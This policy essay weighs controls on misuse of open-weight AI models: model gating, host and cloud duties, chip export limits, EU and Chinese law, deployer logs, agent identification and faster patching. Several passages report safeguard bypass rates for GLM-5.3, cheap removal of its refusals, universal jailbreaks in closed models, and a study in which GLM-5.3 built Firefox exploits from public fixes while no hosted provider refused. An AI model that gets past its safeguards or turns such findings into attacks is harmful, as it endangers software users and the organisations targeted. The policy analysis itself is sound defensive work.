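Repositories can require people to apply before downloading a model. Hugging Face's demonstration page, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, recreates Z.ai's application form for security partners using the site's gating tool, and someone reviews each request by hand. Manual review is practical for a few hundred partners. If all 94,403 people who downloaded the full GLM-5.3 in its first eight days had applied, and each review had taken ten minutes, the reviews would have taken about 15,700 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work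 for one person.

Gating also depends on every approved person keeping the files private, because any of them can upload a copy elsewhere. Copying is normal and usually harmless on these sites. For example, the account SinterForge holds a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and another user stores weight files for the company's *Kimi K3*. Forkast puts K3's weights at 1.4 terabytes, which would take just over three hours to download at one gigabit per second.

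Takedowns are also hard to enforce once people have copied a model. In August 2024, Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users soon put up a mirror on the same site. Hugging Face could have removed the mirror, since it can recognize identical files, but modified or compressed versions are harder to match. It also has no control over ModelScope, where Chinese developers publish many of the same models, or over copies on people's own drives.

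Removing a model from a repository still deters casual users, and hosts with a reputation to protect may then drop it too. Removal works best in the first hours after an upload, before many people have copies, so a repository would need to scan new models for obvious dangers before listing them. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, so most of that scanning would have to be automatic and shallow.

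### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion toward retaining employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The deal had not closed as of early December.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, would then also own the largest model repository. Through the two businesses, it could see which organizations download strong models and which buy the hardware to run them. But Nvidia earns more when more people run models on their own machines, so it has little commercial reason to restrict downloads. Huang, its chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia chips.

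The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). An owner that can remove dangerous models from the platform can also make competitors' models harder to find. Nvidia's ownership might make oversight easier in one respect, because the company needs export licences from the US government and so has strong reasons to cooperate when officials ask it to remove something. But officials could also use that leverage to ask for removals without good reason.

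### Duties on hosts and clouds

If hosts handle 60% of use, as in the earlier example, a rule that raised the fraction they check from 10% to 80% would raise the monitored share of all use by 42 percentage points. No other control in this section could restore as much of the visibility that closed providers now have.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rule had not been finalized when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the training reports, although the identity checks came from an earlier order, issued in January 2021.

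Even in force, the rule would have left a large gap. It was written for companies that rent out machines on which customers can run software they choose, so it would have covered self-hosting on a rented cloud, but probably not an inference host that only sells a model's answers. It also focused on foreigners, and a cloud company would have to identify which customers are American before it could exempt them.

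Hosts can easily recover the cost of an identity check from regular customers but not from occasional ones. DNA suppliers pay $14.04 for a manual check and $1.18 for one done with help from AI. A host with the same costs and a 25% gross margin would need $56 of sales to cover a manual check and $4.72 to cover an AI-assisted one. At 1.84 cents a request, that is about 3,050 and 260 requests.

If a government exempted small accounts for this reason, an attacker could split the work among several of them. A better compromise would be to let anyone use weak models with little checking and require identification for the strongest ones. Hosts and regulators would then have to agree on a list of strong models and update it as developers publish new ones.

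Hosts would also need rules about what to do with a suspicious request. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, though it doesn't require them to look for it. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An inference host answers requests instead of storing users' content, so it may not count as a hosting service. Lawmakers could settle this by naming inference hosts in the act.

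A duty to report would fail if hosts sent the police thousands of false alarms, so the law would have to limit the duty to serious threats that a person has reviewed. Attackers could also pass an identity check by using a front company, a stolen account or a reseller, but investigators would still have a record to start from.

### What chip controls can reach

The US government requires licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. A Chinese company can still rent such chips from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, because remote use ordinarily doesn't count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use too. The House passed it in September 2024, but it lapsed without a Senate vote. The House passed a new version in January 2026, but it had not become law when the department cut off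 Anthropic's models that June.

Smuggling is the other gap. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported chips include a way to verify their location. Nvidia announced optional software for this in December 2025.

Location verification can work by timing a chip's reply to a server. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key and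 uses it on another machine near the server.

A location check also shows the seller only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. It takes years to cover most hardware. If the number of AI chips doubles every year, none are retired, and only new ones have the check, the check covers half of all chips after one year and 88% after three.

Chip controls can restrict large deployments because these need many chips. The eight-accelerator server in the earlier example produced about 138 million tokens a day. A host producing a trillion tokens a day would need about 7,200 such servers, or 58,000 chips. A shipment of that size is hard to hide, and a country without the chips will have trouble serving its models to the world. But criminals who want to run GLM-5.3 themselves need only one server or a few small machines, and a weak model runs on a laptop. Export controls can't track hardware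 in such small quantities unless they restrict every gaming computer.

Chip controls may therefore affect which hosts carry the traffic more than they prevent misuse. If Chinese developers are short of chips, more foreign customers will use their open models through hosts in the United States, Europe or Singapore, where governments could impose duties on the hosts. This advantage may not last. According to noze, GLM-5.3's published instructions covered Huawei's Ascend chips from the first day, and each new restriction gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch to Ascend. The restrictions also reduce American chip makers' sales.

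### What European law asks of developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two requirements.

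Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, criticize this lighter treatment because a developer can qualify for it without opening its datasets, which outsiders need to hold the developer accountable. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict use by the size of the user, so Z.ai's $10 billion condition may disqualify GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is under the MIT licence, should still qualify.

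The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Whether or not the weights are open, the developer must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protecting a model against theft makes little sense once the developer has given the weights away. The voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply, accepts that they can't easily monitor open models after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it puts more weight on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

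A threshold based on computation can miss models that nearly match the leaders with less of it. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took only 58% of the threshold amount but scored close to GPT-5, which was far above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, but it would have to do so quickly to keep up with models that arrive every few weeks.

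The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model through an API or by examining its source code, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in Europe or order a recall. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or up to €15 million if that revenue is below €500 million. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

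These powers work best before a model is published. The Commission can make a developer test a model properly and can punish one that doesn't, but a recall order can't retrieve downloaded weights. A developer with no office, assets or customers in Europe may also ignore a fine. The Act's model duties apply to developers, so a host that serves unmodified weights appears to have few duties, which is a more serious gap for the misuse described earlier.

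### China's draft export rules

The strongest open-weight models mostly come from China, so Chinese law could do more to control their release than European law. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would require advance registration for some exports.

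China's proposed rules on AI exports would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final version treats posting weights on a public website as deployment abroad, a Chinese developer might need permission to publish a model that is good at hacking. Foreigners could still use the model through the developer's own service, where the developer can refuse them, so the rules would restore the chokepoint but leave it under Chinese control.

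That reading may be too generous. The rules' stated purpose is to protect China's national security and keep core technology in the country, so officials might approve a model that mainly endangers banks in other countries. They may also prefer to let open models spread, since these have won Chinese companies many foreign users. The rules would also come too late for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Privacy, competition and jurisdiction

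If the law required every host to identify customers and inspect requests, more companies would hold sensitive information, and some would lose it. Dragos's test has already found several hosts leaking prompts. A careful law could reduce this risk, because a host can screen each request as it arrives without storing it, and keep only the exchanges that a classifier flags, for a limited time. A separate company could check the customer's identity and give the host only a confirmation and a case number, which police could trace with a court order. But as with zero retention, the host couldn't search most past use for patterns of misuse.

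Hospitals and law firms could still host models themselves, as some already do. Any exemption that lets them avoid monitoring would let others avoid it too, unless the cloud company at least knows who is renting the machine.

The competition objection is that fixed duties hurt small companies most, and that dominant companies will use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals. Z.ai's licence, for example, lets it decide the scope of the review that its largest potential competitors must pass, although Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.3. An independent body could run such reviews to published standards, and governments could fund free screening tools like those several groups already provide for DNA. Smaller hosts would still have to employ someone to handle reports. But if only large hosts had duties, careful companies would lose customers to careless ones, and attackers could use the exempt hosts.

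Jurisdiction is the hardest objection, because a host can move to a country without rules while its customers stay where they are. Governments have some influence over hosts abroad. They can refuse to buy from uncertified hosts and require their contractors to do the same, much as American research grants led a German DNA supplier to improve its screening. They can also impose legal duties on payment companies and marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which many foreign hosts need to reach customers. A host that takes cryptocurrency and advertises on criminal forums will escape these measures, but it will have fewer ordinary customers. It therefore can't spread the cost of a large model over as many users, and police will have more reason to investigate anyone who pays it.

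## Controls on deployers, users and targets

An attacker who owns a server, or has an account with a host that ignores the law, can escape most controls on releases, hosts and chips. Other controls apply no matter who runs the model. Governments can put duties on deployers (the companies that build models into their products) and prosecute people who use models to commit crimes. Owners of software, laboratories and bank accounts can make those targets harder to attack.

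### Knowing which models are running

In their joint November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China put one group of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". They consider a model that a company has adapted and renamed far harder to trace than a piece of telephone equipment.

Smalley lists two remedies among the report's 12 recommendations: an AI bill of materials, which would name the models in a product, and a standard for recording where each model came from.

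Customers couldn't easily check such a list. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can identify an exact copy of published weights, but even slight retraining changes the hash, so the list would depend mostly on companies being honest. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, and its customers learned this only because an outsider worked it out.

An inventory is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a model. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component of many Java programs, and companies spent weeks finding out which of their programs used it. Models can have hidden flaws too. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. DoorDash was able to tell the committees how many Chinese model families it had deployed,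 so it could presumably find the affected products faster than a company without such records.

### Logs, liability and insurance

An inventory doesn't show what people use the models for, but a deployer can also log who sent each request, which the developer and the host often can't see. If police learn that someone wrote malware with a particular coding tool, the tool's maker may be the only company that can connect the request to a customer. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Coding tools probably don't count as high-risk, though they are more useful to hackers than most systems that do.

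Storing logs is cheap. If each of the 80,000 exchanges Airbnb's assistant handles every day took up 8 kilobytes, six months of logs would total about 117 gigabytes and cost a few dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Protecting the logs from theft and employing people to investigate complaints would cost much more.

Regulators could also require deployers to report serious incidents, so that other deployers can avoid similar ones. This is easiest in industries that already have inspectors, such as banking, and harder for a start-up that sells a general chatbot and has no inspector. In guidance issued in 2011, American bank regulators told banks to keep an inventory of their mathematical models, and an inspector who checks that inventory can ask about language models too.

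Liability covers more companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a company builds a free model into something it sells and a defect injures a customer, the company is liable, even if the volunteers who gave the model away are not. This liability gives deployers a reason to test the models they download. It does less to address deliberate misuse, because a bank that loses money to hackers would struggle to show that the hackers' coding tool was defective.

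Insurers could make inventories and logs a condition of cover, but they have little data on losses for setting prices. Since January 2026, standard wording has allowed American insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and those that do have no reason to inspect how policyholders use it.

Deployers can also screen requests themselves, and those who use GLM-5.3 probably should, because Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques in simulated tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes one screening tool, Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

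### Rules for government suppliers

The House report also recommends that federal agencies and their contractors stop using Chinese models for government work, with few exceptions, and that operators of critical infrastructure not use them for high-risk functions. According to MeriTalk, an earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to China's Communist Party unless Congress and the White House budget office approved.

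Contractors have strong reasons to obey such rules, because they want the contract and because, under the False Claims Act, a company that lies to the government to get paid can owe three times what the government lost. The rules don't deter criminals who aren't bidding for federal work. They can also miss contractors who don't know which models their suppliers run.

Removing Chinese telecom equipment from American networks has been slow even though the equipment is visible. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE hardware. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Chinese telecom companies had kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns.

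For oversight of misuse, where a model was developed matters less than who runs it. A contractor that replaced Alibaba's Qwen with an American open-weight model would be no easier to monitor. Congress is advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the bill succeeds, customers will have better substitutes for closed models, which could speed up the move away from API providers. But the US government could more easily test models before release if their developers were American.

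There is demand for such models. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, with six Chinese models ahead of it, though Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the report. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) was already asking whether cyber defenders had to choose between American models that were expensive or restricted and Chinese models that were cheap and capable.

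Software companies want to remain free to use open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported in December that the Business Software Alliance had told lawmakers that these models lower AI costs and bring other benefits to companies across many industries. The savings are real and are a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against requiring inventories and logs, which would still let companies use any model they like.

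### The September advisory

The House committees also relied on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through APIs, cloud platforms, resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations".

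Their main recommendations are for American AI developers, not for companies deciding whether to deploy a Chinese model. Developers should look for warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. They should subtly change their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. They should also compare records with cloud companies and API marketplaces, because distillers spread their requests over many services.

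Sharing records could also help against other misuse, since hackers split their work between providers too. Secretly changing answers is harder to defend, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Fable users at least see a notice when a classifier blocks a request.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development. If they are right, stricter account checks would slow open-weight models down. But some details in the advisory look wrong. It dates DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, among the source models.

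### Checking users and their agents

Hacking and fraud are crimes even when the criminal uses a self-hosted model. But police mostly enforce these laws after the harm is done, and only against people they can find and arrest. When someone self-hosts, the best evidence may be on their own computer, so investigators have to identify the suspect before they can read that evidence.

Companies can check some users earlier, when an AI agent contacts their services to book a flight or move money. In one method, the company behind the agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The service's operator checks the signature to identify the company, and can complain to it or block its agents if they misbehave.

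An attacker's agent can leave out the signature and imitate a person using a browser. If the service turns away all unsigned visitors, ordinary people have to prove who they are to read a page. A better compromise is to allow anonymous browsing but ask for identification before risky actions, such as adding a new recipient for bank transfers. These checks don't help if the attacker breaks in through a software flaw instead of using the service as a customer.

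Some companies prefer to keep agents out. The Record reported in November 2026 that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using agents. Blocking can also serve a company's commercial interests. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

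Payment companies can put pressure on businesses that have no other regulator. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image generators and the pictures they make, lost its card processor over sexually explicit material. This made business harder for Civitai, but the site stayed online and turned to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. The pressure affected legal as well as illegal material.

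Platforms and app stores can act on what they see without knowing which model produced it. A social network can remove a group of fake accounts for posting in coordination, even if the text came from a model running on a laptop. But the platform sees only the posts, so it can find the operation only after it has started.

### Firefox's unshipped fixes

Software makers can protect targets faster by fixing flaws before attackers can exploit them. Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox, published in October 2026, suggests that they have very little time to do this.

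Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before shipping them to users. It describes them as ordinary improvements (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026) and keeps its reports on security bugs private until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). But anyone can read the changed code, and an attacker who works out what it fixes can attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users the patch gap.

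Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information public on that version's release day. They told the model to look for fixes that hadn't shipped, then let it work without help for up to 48 hours. Its goal was to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

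Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, because the researchers first had to build a realistic offline environment and run preliminary tests. A criminal starting from nothing would probably spend more than $1,000, but wouldn't need the offline environment. The researchers spent about as much trying to attack Google Chrome, but failed. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded.

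The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

In the same test, the researchers ran GLM-5.3 through companies' hosted services, including Z.ai's own. No provider refused the requests, and no safeguards were triggered. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. The providers could have stopped the work but didn't, so at least for this kind of request, hosted use of GLM-5.3 was little better protected against misuse than self-hosted use.

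### How much faster updates help

In September, Mozilla began releasing new versions of Firefox every two weeks instead of every month, as *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September* (Sneddon, 2026) had announced. Counting the smaller updates in between, Firefox and Chrome now both release an update about once a week.

A simple calculation shows what this gains. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment in a release cycle of T days and ships at the end of the cycle. If an attacker needs a days to build an attack, users are exposed for an average of

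(T − a)² / 2T days

| Time between releases | Average exposure if an attack takes 2 days | Average exposure if it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| 14 days | 5.1 days | 6.5 days |
| 7 days | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| 1 day | None | 3 hours |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases therefore removes most of the exposure, but faster attacks offset part of that reduction. The real figures are higher, because fixes can spend extra time in a test version and users don't all update at once. Firefox has about 200 million users, so if 5% of them updated a week late, 10 million people would still be exposed.

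Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is awkward for open-source projects because their volunteers need to see the code. Keeping the code closed may not hide the fixes either, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work them out from compiled Windows programs. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do this.

Very fast updates also leave less time for testing, and a bad update can stop a hospital's computers just as an attack can. Large organizations often delay updates for that reason. But in May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had released the fix.

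### Fraud and dangerous DNA

Verification can stop a fraud even when the fake is convincing. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. Calling one of those colleagues on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. This check works just as well whether the criminals made the video with a closed service or on their own computer.

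Banks have more reason to check for fraud when they bear the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so a bank that lets a fraudster open an account pays half of any refund for money sent to that account. Customers also face delayed payments and awkward questions because of the checks.

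DNA suppliers can similarly refuse a dangerous order whichever model helped to design it, though many still don't screen.

### Four tests

The table compares these measures with monitoring by API providers.

| Measure | Can it stop harm beforehand? | Does it reach self-hosted use? | Who pays? | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider monitoring | Yes, if the provider notices | No | Providers, and users whose innocent requests they block | Providers inspect private requests |
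| Deployer duties | Sometimes, if the deployer screens requests | Only inside companies' products | Deployers and their customers | More companies keep logs |
| Procurement rules | Rarely, for misuse | Only at agencies and contractors | Contractors and taxpayers | Little |
| Criminal law | Mostly through deterrence | Yes, if police can find the user | Taxpayers | Police search suspects' devices |
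| Agent identification | For actions that require it | Yes, where services enforce it | Services and agents' operators | Less anonymous use of the web |
| Payment and platform checks | Sometimes, by stopping a payment or removing an app | Yes | Payment companies and platforms | Companies examine payments and posts |
| Faster patching | Yes | Yes | Software makers and their customers | Almost none |
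| DNA screening | Yes | Yes, except on unscreened machines | Suppliers and laboratories | Suppliers examine orders and identities |
| Fraud verification | Yes | Yes | Banks and delayed customers | Banks learn more about payments |

Protecting targets does best on the first two tests, and patching involves almost no loss of privacy. But each target needs its own protection. A provider that bans a hacker protects every company the hacker might have attacked with that model, while a bank that fixes its software protects only itself, and the hacker can try another bank. Protecting targets also moves the cost to potential victims, some of whom can't afford it.

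### Can resilience be enough?

People who favour resilience expect attackers to have capable models and want society to concentrate on withstanding attacks. Thirty-two technology companies and industry groups took much of this position in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The June shutdown supports the second argument, since it cut off vetted defenders along with everyone else. The signatories included Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, but also OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models.

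Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, and its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated.

Delangue's argument holds best where defenders can repair the damage and learn from each attempt. If verification stops 90% of frauds of similar size, losses fall by about 90%. But some attacks only need to succeed once. If ten people try to release a dangerous virus, and the defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If prevention at the source cuts the number of attempts to three, the chance falls to 27%. If the defences also become 99% effective, it falls to 3%.

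Source controls also have weaknesses. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix these after release. The House report estimates that cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost only about $4,400. Prevention at the source therefore has to happen before a model's release and cover every developer whose models are capable enough.

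The two approaches also depend on each other. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities while Mythos Preview was restricted. The partners had that head start only because Anthropic could refuse access to everyone else. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which would give defenders about that long to fix such vulnerabilities and get users to install the fixes.

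Resilience is a reasonable main strategy against fraud and much ordinary hacking. It is a poor one against a new virus, because even the unusually fast COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the genome to the first approval in Britain. Attacks on power stations and hospitals fall in between. The owners of these facilities can repair most systems, but some run equipment whose makers no longer issue updates, and a patient may die before a hospital's computers are working again.
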